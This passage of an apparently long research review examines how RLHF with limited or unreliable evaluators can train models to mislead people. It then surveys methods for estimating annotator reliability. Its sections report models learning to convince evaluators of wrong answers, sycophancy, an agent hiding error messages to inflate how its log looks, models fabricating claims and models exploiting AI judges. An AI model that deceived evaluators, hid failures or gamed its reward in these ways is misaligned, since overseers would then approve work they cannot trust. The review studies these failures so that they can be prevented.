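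The models were small, at about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of arguments in this task and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too little human feedback on programs to fit a reward model, so they used a simulated evaluator. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the simulated evaluator rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Its verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

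The researchers then recruited people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

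| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' accuracy fell from little better than chance to worse than chance. The low starting accuracy is unsurprising, since most people need about 15 minutes to read a passage of this length.

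The evaluators seem to have tried as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs, 558 seconds compared with 540. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading conditions and for 90% of those who judged programs, so a few easily misled people do not explain the result.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the gold labels. Correctness then improved, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning alone.

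The evaluators were competent readers and programmers who lacked time, so the experiment uses limited time as a proxy for limited expertise. A layperson with a whole day to judge a legal brief might make different mistakes than a rushed expert would. Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less capable evaluators.

### The missing passages

The reading results are weaker evidence than they first appeared. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports, from an inspection of the code, that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage. Each received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding persuasive but had little basis for rewarding a correct answer.

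The model being trained also lacked most of the passage, because the code cut it to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. In their rerun of the original experiment, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passage, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original experiment. When they used the newer model and prompt with the incomplete passage, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so changing the model or prompt must also have made some difference.

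Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was part of the design. Human judges in earlier research also lacked the whole passage, although Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help in checking the arguments. A reward model without the passage is a reasonable stand-in for an annotator who cannot check a claim. But Wen and colleagues' paper described its pipeline as standard, and its text did not discuss the missing passages. The reading experiment is therefore better evidence about training on a reward with almost no information about correctness than about RLHF in general.

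Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. The original measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the models Wen and colleagues trained. A model with 72% accuracy might also have become more convincing in the 28% of cases it got wrong, but the replication did not test this.

They didn't rerun the programming experiment either. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to check. These flaws are less severe than the missing passages, so the programming result is probably more reliable. But it came from training on a simulated evaluator, and a reward model fitted to real programmers' judgements might not have had the same effect.

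### When training increases sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. Shapira and colleagues prove a condition for when RLHF increases it. Take a question in which the user expresses a false belief, and let p be the share of the model's answers that agree with the belief before training. Training changes this share by:

change = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

M₁ is the average of exp(k × score) over answers that agree with the user, M₀ is the average over answers that don't, and Z is the average over all answers. The numerator is the covariance between agreement and exp(k × score). Sycophancy increases if and only if this covariance is positive, which happens when exp(k × score) is higher on average for answers that agree with the user than for answers that don't.

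Suppose 30% of the answers agree with the user and score 1, while the rest correct the user and score 0.5. At k = 2, training raises the share of agreeing answers to 54%. If only 1% had agreed at the start, the share would rise to 2.7%. A model that rarely gives in to users before training is therefore less vulnerable to a biased reward.

Under light training, whether the share of agreeing answers rises or falls depends only on which group has the higher average score. A few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction under heavy training. Suppose correcting answers still score 0.5, but nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3, for an average of 0.3. At k = 0.1, the share of agreeing answers falls from 30% to 29.7%, but at k = 2 it rises to 87%. A developer who tested only light training could wrongly conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

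Shapira and colleagues trace the scores back to annotators' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices, agreeing answers have the higher average score exactly when the log-odds of annotators choosing the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs, are above zero. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. For example, if they win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly below zero.

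Annotators might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Experts who recognise the misconception should be less likely to favour agreement for the second reason, but they may still like a supportive tone. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asks a question also judges the answers, since that person already holds the misconception.

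Researchers have measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. For each question containing a false belief, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The reward models favoured correction on most questions, but on roughly 30% to 40% they encouraged sycophancy by giving the agreeing answers a higher average score.

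The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a simple way to optimise for a reward without further training. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. The theorems describe an idealised process with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so this test was a useful check on whether the prediction holds without those conditions.

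Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = log(M₁ / M₀) / k

If this number is negative, the penalty is zero. In the first example, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the advantage of agreeing answers and keeps their share at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the original, the corrected model is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The correction stops sycophancy from increasing but does not reduce it below its original level.

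They did not test this correction in training, although they report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement and someone who knows which of the user's beliefs are false. On specialised questions, lay annotators often lack that knowledge, so the correction still depends on experts or another trusted source.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

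More knowledge does not help evaluators who never see the relevant evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who judge an AI system's work from an incomplete record, such as a log file. The evaluators choose according to what they believe probably happened, so a behaviour's apparent value can differ from its true value. RLHF favours the behaviour with the highest apparent value.

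Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the behaviour that is truly best:

- In deceptive inflation, the system's behaviour looks better than the best behaviour does, and evaluators overestimate its results by more on average.
- In overjustification, evaluators underestimate the system's results by less, but the results are truly worse.

Suppose an AI agent has installed a graphics driver and can either stop or try to install a second package. Stopping is worth 1 in total and a successful installation is worth 11. A failure is worth −4 if the log shows it and −5 if the agent suppresses the error message. If the log contains nothing about the second package, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

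In the first situation, installation succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who sees no message thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. In the second, installation succeeds 10% of the time, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

| | Stop | Try and log errors | Try and hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First situation, true value | 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| First situation, apparent value | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
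| Second situation, true value | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Second situation, apparent value | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, the best policy logs errors, but RLHF selects one that hides them. The evaluator values a silent log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5, so a hidden failure looks better than one that the log reports, an effect called deceptive inflation.

An evaluator who put the chance of a hidden failure above 83% would remove the incentive to hide errors. But in the second situation, suspicion leads to a different problem, called overjustification. Stopping is now the best action, but the evaluator values the silent log it leaves at −4.4. RLHF therefore selects an installation attempt that will probably fail, because the log will at least show what happened.

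Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If RLHF selects behaviour that is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not have the highest apparent value, then the selected behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, and it optimistically assumes that evaluators choose consistently according to their beliefs.

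A developer who knows what evaluators believe could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward. In small simulations, this produced the best behaviour in three of four settings, although the researchers attribute one of the three to luck. The method failed in the first situation above because hiding errors doesn't change the log when installation succeeds, so the evaluator's choices cannot show whether a success with error-hiding is worth more or less than an ordinary one. A second theorem describes exactly what the choices leave undetermined. In some cases, even unlimited comparisons would not reveal which behaviour is best.

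The same reasoning partly applies to a lay annotator who sees a whole program but cannot understand it. The difference is that an expert could judge the program from the same text, but not even an expert could recover an error message that the agent had suppressed.

### Newer models

Some evidence comes from models in public use. Chandna and colleagues, who are sceptical of the reading experiment, accept that training on users' feedback has led production systems to mislead people. Shapira and colleagues cite a report in which OpenAI attributes a decline in its models' behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. But none of the studies in this section measured how often people accept a current frontier model's mistakes before and after RLHF, so the size of the effect in such models is unknown.

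Recent experiments have mostly replaced human evaluators with AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to convince a weaker AI judge that its answers to hard mathematics problems were correct, as a baseline for testing a method of helping the judge. The model's accuracy peaked at about 73%, compared with 77% for a model trained on the correct answers, and then declined while the reward kept rising. The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

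This matches the pattern in the table of correct and convincing answers, except that some models show no initial improvement. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics in 12 pairings with AI judges. The judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance rates, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. With a judge of about 1 billion parameters, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 62% to almost 100%.

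Training on correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges' mistakes seem to have held it back. The smaller model made no clear gain even with correct answers, so we can infer little about the judges from its lack of improvement. Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of training, but even the best accepted a tidy solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

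Wang also asked whether the judge's ability matters more than the gap in ability between the judge and the model being trained. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled sooner because it was the weaker of the two judges. If the same holds for people, hiring someone who knows more than the model but still misses many errors may not be enough. But Wang tested only 12 pairings, too few to settle the question, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged.

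In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials and rewarded them for increasing a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. With a sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

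Some of these fabrications were unintentional. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether specific fabricated claims were true, versions from later in training were worse at recognising the same claims as false. A model can therefore become more misleading without detecting its own errors, so asking it to check its claims may not expose the problem.

Testing a model with a different judge may not reveal its errors either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against AI judges that reason before deciding learned to produce adversarial outputs that exploit weaknesses in the judging. These outputs also scored highly with the stronger judge used as the study's gold standard and did well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark scored by AI judges.

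## Can the feedback itself show who is reliable?

If developers knew how reliable each annotator was, they could give the more reliable ones more influence on the reward. Usually nobody has measured this, so the only evidence is the feedback itself. Several methods try to estimate reliability by using all the annotators' choices to produce a set of answers, then checking how well each annotator's choices fit those answers.

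### Estimating answers and annotators together

Dawid and Skene published the basic method in 1979. It estimates each annotator's error rates without gold labels, as Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues explain in *REALM* (2026).

Suppose several people answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. We start by taking the majority answer to each. One person agrees with the majority 90 times and another 55 times. We recompute the answers, weighting each vote by the log-odds that the voter is right, so the first person's vote counts about eleven times as much as the second's. Some answers change, which changes people's agreement rates, and we repeat both steps until the results settle. The full method also lets error rates depend on the true answer, since someone may rarely miss a "yes" but often mistake a "no" for a "yes".

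Chen and colleagues extended the idea to pairwise comparisons in 2013 with a method called Crowd-BT. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give its formula:

P(A preferred to B) = q × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

Here q is the annotator's reliability and σ is again the logistic function. With probability q the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, and otherwise they choose as if every reward had the opposite sign. At q = 0.5, they are equally likely to choose either option.

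These random flips happen as often on easy comparisons as on hard ones. Under the β model, errors become rare as the gap grows. The table compares two annotators who are equally accurate when the gap is one point.

| Gap in intended reward | Crowd-BT with q = 0.8 | β = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% correct | 64% correct |
| 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 10 | 80% | 99.7% |

Crowd-BT suits someone who sometimes answers without looking, and β suits someone who finds close comparisons difficult. Neither describes a careful person who consistently misses one kind of mistake.

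*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses BBQ, a model closely related to Crowd-BT in which an annotator either follows the Bradley-Terry model or chooses at random. Reversing 20% of judgements has the same effect as replacing 40% of them with random choices, so the two models are equivalent for annotators who do better than chance, but only Crowd-BT can represent those who do worse.

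### How BoRaEM works

Shejole and colleagues' own method, BoRaEM, uses the β formula with one β for each annotator. It needs to know only who made each comparison, which two items they saw and which one they chose. It then works as follows:

1. **Start with estimates.** Every reward starts at 0 and every β at 0.8.
2. **Weight the comparisons.** For each comparison, let d be the chosen item's estimated reward minus the rejected item's, and let u = β × d. The weight is κ = tanh(u/2) / (2u), or 0.25 when u is zero. It falls to 0.12 when u is 4.
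3. **Update each β.** The new value is the sum of the annotator's d values, divided by 2 × (the sum of κd²) + 2.
4. **Update the rewards.** With the β values held fixed, the method solves a set of linear equations for the rewards that best fit all the weighted comparisons.
5. **Rescale and repeat.** The method shifts the rewards so that they average zero, scales them to a standard size and adjusts the β values to compensate. It returns to step 2 until the fit stops improving.

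The weights in step 2 replace the logistic curve with a parabola, so steps 3 and 4 have exact solutions. The extra 2 in step 3 pulls β towards zero for people who have made few comparisons.

Suppose an annotator with β = 0.8 has judged ten pairs, each with an estimated gap of one point. If they agreed with the current ranking on eight pairs, their new β is 0.89. It is 0 if they agreed on five and −0.89 if they agreed on two. In step 4, an annotator's judgments have no influence if their β is 0, and count in favour of the items they rejected if it is negative.

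The published algorithm updates β before the rewards. In the first round, when all rewards are zero, this order would set every β to zero and the method would never recover, so the program presumably updates the rewards first.

Shejole and colleagues prove that the fit never gets worse from one round to the next, although the method may settle on a solution that isn't the best. They also prove a limit on how far each round's update can be from the best available one, but this proof assumes rewards between −0.1 and 0.1. Since their model caps β at 1, even the best annotator would then choose correctly at most 55% of the time, so the proof doesn't cover comparisons that competent people find easy.

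### Scale and direction

Because choices depend only on the product of β and the reward gap, doubling every β and halving every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged. Reversing the signs of both has no effect either. Suppose nine annotators prefer A to B and one prefers B. Perhaps A is better and the nine are competent, or B is better and the nine are adversarial. The formula fits both stories equally well, and collecting more comparisons from the same people would not help. (If β can also vary from one comparison to the next, the choices settle even less, as Xing's results showed.)

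BoRaEM sets the scale of the rewards by convention in step 5. The choice of scale does not affect the ranking, but a developer who used the rewards for RLHF would have to adjust the penalty for moving away from the starting model to suit that scale.

The direction has to come from an assumption about people. Every β starts at 0.8, so the first ranking follows most of the choices, and annotators who disagree with it then receive low or negative values. This starting point amounts to assuming that most of the feedback is competent, though Shejole and colleagues call it neutral.

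Under the same formulas, starting every β at −0.8 should reverse the final ranking. Yet Shejole and colleagues report identical performance from positive and negative starting values. Their code or scoring must correct the direction in a step that the paper does not describe.

Other methods fix the direction differently. According to Shejole and colleagues, Chen's team used gold labels to set the annotators' starting values. BBQ rules out adversarial annotators by modeling the worst annotator as one who chooses at random. If most annotators preferred the worse items, BBQ would fit a reversed ranking and treat the annotators who were right as if they were guessing.

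An item of known quality can serve as an outside check. Aczel and colleagues collected comparisons of compressed images from people they had not screened, with the original image among the options. BBQ ranked the original first, while Crowd-BT and a Bradley-Terry model without annotator reliability did not. They had no true ranking for most of their real data, so they measured whether a method gave stable results when they resampled the comparisons. This test would miss an error that annotators share, because that error would also be stable across resamples.

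### Real crowds and added spammers

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two sets of real comparisons with known answers. In one, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. The table gives the share of item pairs that each method put in the right order.

| Task | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | BoRaEM |
|---|---|---|---|
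| Older face (9,150 photos) | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Harder passage (472 passages) | 68.0% | 70.0% | 69.6% |

The gains over ordinary Bradley-Terry are small, especially for faces. One likely reason is that the people who collected the face data had already removed workers who failed gold questions with large age differences, so few careless workers remained for BoRaEM to find.

The researchers then added artificial workers to the real ones. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. As their share rose to 44% of the pool, the ranking from ordinary Bradley-Terry became much worse, while BoRaEM and two related β methods held up best, followed by Crowd-BT. This is good evidence that such methods can handle spam. But the added workers never formed a majority, so the experiment did not test what happens when the assumption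 about direction fails.

Estimating reliability can also make results worse. In simulations with no adversarial workers and few comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry did better than BoRaEM, because BoRaEM had to estimate hundreds of extra parameters from the limited data.

BoRaEM would be difficult to apply directly to RLHF because it estimates a separate reward for every item. This is feasible when each photo appears in about 55 comparisons, but a language model's output may appear in only one. An RLHF version would need a reward model that generalizes from one output to another, and Shejole and colleagues leave this to future work.

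### Learning reliability during fine-tuning

Ghiasvand and colleagues' method, REALM, does carry information between questions, because it learns the annotators' reliability while fine-tuning a language model. It works with multiple-choice labels instead of comparisons of outputs. For each annotator it learns a score w between 0 and 1:

P(annotator gives a label) = w × P(model gives that label) + (1 − w) / K

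The formula treats an annotator's label as the model's prediction with probability w and as a random guess among the K options otherwise. If an annotator often gives labels to which the model assigns low probability, their w falls and their labels have less effect on the model.

REALM worked well on real crowds whose members differed greatly in quality. Ghiasvand and colleagues built one pool from workers who had judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, taking the 150 who agreed least with the gold labels and the 150 who agreed most. With one label per comment, a model with 250 million parameters reached 92.4% accuracy using REALM, compared with 84.7% using ordinary fine-tuning. This pool exaggerates the differences found in a normal workforce. REALM made almost no difference on emotion labels from trained raters of similar quality.

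Because the annotators were simulated, REALM's scores could be checked against their true reliability. REALM ranked three annotators correctly in all 15 combinations of dataset and pool. In larger pools the ranking was close to correct, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 1. On tasks with three to five options, annotators who were right 90% of the time received scores from 0.81 to 0.99.

On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, an equally good annotator scored only 0.28 when the other two were poor. A small part of the shortfall comes from the definition of w. A guess between two options is right half the time, so 90% accuracy corresponds to a w of 0.8. The rest arises because guesses are hard to distinguish from informed answers when there are only two options. Pairwise comparisons also have two options, so scores learned from preference data may have the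 same weakness.

The PIQA test also shows how a method can learn the right answers when most labels are wrong. Only 37% of the labels were correct, and the two poor annotators were right 10% of the time. Guessing on a two-choice question would be right half the time, so these annotators were systematically wrong, although Ghiasvand and colleagues call them near-random. The largest model was 26% accurate after ordinary fine-tuning and 76% accurate with REALM.

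The labels alone cannot explain this success. A model that had learned the reversed answers would have fitted the labels better, because it would have agreed with two annotators instead of one. The missing information probably came from what the language model had learned about the physical world before fine-tuning. The results for different learning rates support this explanation. The 250-million-parameter model's accuracy on PIQA was about 41% when the reliability scores changed slowly and 66% when they changed quickly. It seems that the poor annotators had to be identified before the model learned their mistakes.

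### Reliability that depends on context

One score per annotator is too coarse for the expertise problem. Ghiasvand and colleagues instead give each annotator a separate score for each of three datasets. This requires knowing in advance which dataset a question belongs to. In simulations where each annotator was good at only one dataset, the separate scores raised the largest model's accuracy from 54.9% to 61.4%.

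Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict β from facts about the annotator, such as age, education and familiarity with language models:

β = x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + …

The x values describe the annotator, and the method learns the γ values together with the reward. The first term has no γ because one part of β must be known and non-zero to fix the scale and direction. In their study of PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, Liu, Lu and Sun used the first trait in their list for this term, which assumes that the trait raises reliability by exactly one unit. If it lowered reliability, the best-fitting rewards would be reversed.

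The estimated β was 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models than for the comparison group, and 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64. Fluent English added only 0.009. But PRISM has no gold labels for these judgements, so β measures how closely a group's judgements match the reward fitted to everyone, and a group with unusual tastes would look unreliable. The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow, because they treat the comparisons as independent even though only 1,500 people made them.

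No verified experts took part. In this model, β varies by person but not by question. In simulations, the confidence intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. The experiments with language models tested whether allowing for uncertainty in the reward helps when choosing among answers, not whether a varying β produces a better reward than a fixed one.

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjust the Bradley-Terry model according to how well a judgement is likely to match the annotator's true preferences, given gaps in knowledge, limited resources or cognitive biases. The developer therefore needs to predict reliability before fitting the reward. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe the signals of reliability as the time an annotator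 spends, their clicks, or a model's estimate of the question's difficulty. Singhal and colleagues tested the method with annotators who were likely to be unreliable, and their abstract mentions no experts. The resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

Horter and colleagues object that this approach gives less weight to everyone who faces a difficult question, including those who get it right. In the well-known puzzle they use as an example, people read that Linda is a bright philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it cannot be more probable than the first. Someone who avoids this mistake deserves more weight.

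Their method therefore sets β after seeing the choice. An AI judge estimates D, the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then:

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

θ sets the level of suspicion above which β falls, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and a choice with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. Because β depends on which answer the person chose, the probabilities of the two choices no longer add up to one, so the formula can still weight the data but no longer describes how people choose.

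Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. Their simulated annotators chose the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with the varying β gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for models trained with a fixed β and 42.4% for the model before training.

Much of the knowledge behind this result came from the judge. The gain over a fixed β exceeded 80 percentage points on the 21 kinds of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but was at most one point on the four where its accuracy was close to chance. The comparison also doesn't show whether adjusting β works better than training directly on the judge's verdicts.

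The method also needs some gold labels. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to check whether the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and reversed them where they did. They also used examples with known answers to choose k and θ. No human experts took part, so the experiment does not show that an AI judge can recognise when a lay annotator has missed an error in a specialised field.

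### The lone expert and gold questions

Without outside information, all these methods judge people partly by how well they agree with others. They can therefore rate an expert as less reliable when the lay annotators in the pool share an error.

Suppose nine lay annotators and one expert judge the same 100 pairs of answers. On 60 ordinary pairs, each person is right 90% of the time. In the other 40, the worse answer contains a mistake that is hard to spot. Each lay annotator is right on only 20% of these, and the expert on 90%. The majority vote will be right about the ordinary pairs and wrong about nearly all the others.

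| | Agrees with the consensus | Is actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Each lay annotator | 86% | 62% |
| The expert | 58% | 90% |

If all the gaps are one point, these agreement rates give a β of about 1.8 for each lay annotator and 0.3 for the expert. Estimating reliability works out worse than weighting everyone equally, because the expert, the only one who noticed the mistakes, now has less than a fifth of a lay annotator's weight.

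A similar failure occurred in Ghiasvand and colleagues' simulations. Three annotators labelled every question. One was right 90% of the time, and the other two were each right 10% of the time. On four-option questions, the two poor annotators would agree with each other 28% of the time, but each would agree with the good one only 12% of the time. On a set of school science questions, a model trained on Dawid and Skene's estimated answers was 19% accurate, compared with 43% for majority voting and 57% for REALM. REALM could again use what the language model had already learned, but that would not help if the model had learned the same misconception as the annotators.

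Gold questions, which are ordinary-looking tasks with gold labels, can solve this problem because they compare people's answers with those labels instead of with each other. They also determine the direction of the reward. But they have to test for the kind of mistake that matters. If the gold questions in the example came only from the 60 ordinary pairs, everyone would score 90% and the expert would gain no extra weight.

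If the gold questions matched the full mixture of pairs, they would reveal the true accuracies, 62% for lay annotators and 90% for the expert. The expert's β would rise to 2.2 and each lay annotator's would fall to 0.5. The lay annotators may still outvote the expert. On a typical pair with a hidden mistake, seven of them choose the wrong answer and two the right one, for a net weight of about 2.4 towards the wrong answer, slightly more than the expert's 2.2.

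To correct the error reliably, the developer needs a separate β for pairs with hidden mistakes, which means recognising those pairs without knowing the answer. Sorting pairs by topic might help if the mistakes cluster in, say, medical statistics, but each topic needs its own gold questions. With 25 gold questions, chance alone typically moves the score of someone who is right 62% of the time by about 10 percentage points. Even this rough a measurement would take 250 gold questions per annotator to cover ten topics.

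## Which annotator should be asked, and when?

A developer who has estimated each annotator's β still has to decide whom to ask. Daniels-Koch and Freedman always asked the most reliable annotator, but Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a less reliable one can be more informative.

### What mistakes reveal

A near-perfect annotator shows which of two outputs is better, but not by how much. If A is better than B, someone with β = 50 will choose A practically every time, whether the gap is 1 point or 4. Someone with β = 0.5 will choose A 62% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 4, so we can estimate the gap from how often they mistakenly choose B.

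Barnett and colleagues' algorithm keeps a probability for every possible reward function. When it has a new pair to compare, it works as follows:

1. For each annotator, it calculates how likely each of the two answers is, given the current probabilities and the annotator's β.
2. It calculates how each answer would change the probabilities, and how much error would remain on average.
3. It asks the annotator with the lowest expected error and updates the probabilities with the real answer.

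This rule is greedy, meaning it looks only one answer ahead. The table applies it to two invented situations. In the first, A is known to be better, and gaps of 1 and 4 are equally likely. In the second, the gap is known to be 4, but either output could be better. The figures are the average variance left after one answer, so lower is better.

| Annotator | Size of the gap unknown | Better output unknown |
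|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | 2.25 | 16 |
| β = 0.5 | 2.05 | 6.7 |
| β = 1 | 1.96 | 1.1 |
| β = 50 | 2.25 | 0 |

The rule picks the near-perfect annotator when we don't know which output is better, and the annotator with β = 1 when we know which is better but not by how much.

Unreliability helps only up to a point, because an annotator who is nearly guessing reveals little about the direction or size of a gap. By the information measure in Liu and colleagues' survey, the best annotator for estimating a gap has a β of about 2.4 divided by the gap and chooses correctly about 92% of the time.

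Barnett and colleagues tested the greedy rule on simulated restaurant recommendations. The reward depended on a restaurant's cleanliness, its spiciness and whether it catered for vegans, and 21 simulated annotators had β values from 0 to 4. Over 100 comparisons, repeated with 100 different reward functions, the rule learned the reward more accurately than always asking the most reliable annotator, asking one at random or always asking one with β = 1. It mostly chose annotators with high β at first and lower β later, once the remaining uncertainty was mostly about the size of the differences in reward.

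These annotators were more accurate than you might expect from their β values. The weights ranged from −10 to 10 and two of the features from 1 to 10, so two random restaurants often differed by 20 points or more. At a gap of 20, even an annotator with β = 0.2 is right 98% of the time. The experiment therefore supports asking slightly fallible people instead of almost infallible ones, but not asking people who mostly guess.

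Part of the advantage may also be irrelevant to the recommendations. Doubling every weight would change neither the ranking of restaurants nor a perfect annotator's choices, so only mistakes provide information about the overall scale. Barnett and colleagues included errors in scale in their measure of error, but a system can recommend the best restaurant without estimating the scale.

Liu and colleagues study dual active learning, which selects the question and the annotator together. They prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative, and suggest that developers should therefore not rely only on lawyers to compare legal answers. The theorem alone doesn't justify this advice, because it assumes that everyone makes fewer mistakes as the difference in quality between two answers grows, and non-lawyers' mistakes may not follow that pattern.

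Their results on PRISM suggest modest practical gains. They trained reward models on 5,000 selected comparisons, then used each model to choose among two to four answers that people had already scored out of 100. The table gives the average score of the chosen answers when the method selected comparisons in batches of 50 or 100.

| What the method selected | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
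| Nothing (both random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Questions only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Questions and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |

Selecting both raised the score by 1.0 and 0.5 points. Selecting only the annotators helped with the smaller batches but did slightly worse than random selection with the larger ones.

### When the assumed error curve is wrong

The greedy rule assumes that annotators' mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry curve and that the developer knows each β. The first assumption fails when a lay annotator misses the decisive fact.

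Suppose the security hole in the earlier example makes the program four points worse than an otherwise equal one. An annotator who cannot see the hole will choose each program half the time. An algorithm that assumes β = 0.5 would expect this person to choose the better program 88% of the time, so it will infer from the even split that there is no gap. The greedy rule may even favour such annotators, because it treats their mistakes as measurements of a gap they cannot see.

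*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature of the outputs its own β, which is one way to represent this annotator. A value of zero means the person paid no attention to that feature, so their choice is not evidence of how important it is. With β = 0 for security, the algorithm would not treat the lay annotator's choices as evidence that the hole is harmless. But the algorithm sets these values before it asks each question, based on an assumption about what the person will notice. The developer must therefore already suspect that lay annotators overlook security.

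How much an algorithm learns from a person can depend heavily on whether it models their biases correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this with simulated people whose biases were known, inferring rewards from their actions rather than from comparisons. In one example, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not they care about speed, but a short-sighted driver who wants to go fast starts to overtake. An algorithm that accounts for this bias can therefore learn more from the short-sighted driver. But when the algorithm treated systematic biases as random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour.

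Even when mistakes follow the assumed curve, a wrong β can harm reward learning. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. Suppose an annotator picks the worse of two outputs whose true rewards are two points apart. If the algorithm assumes β = 0.5, this mistake has a probability of 27%, and the true reward remains plausible. If it assumes β = 5, the probability is below 1 in 20,000, so a single mistake almost rules out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues advise developers who can't estimate β accurately to choose a low estimate.

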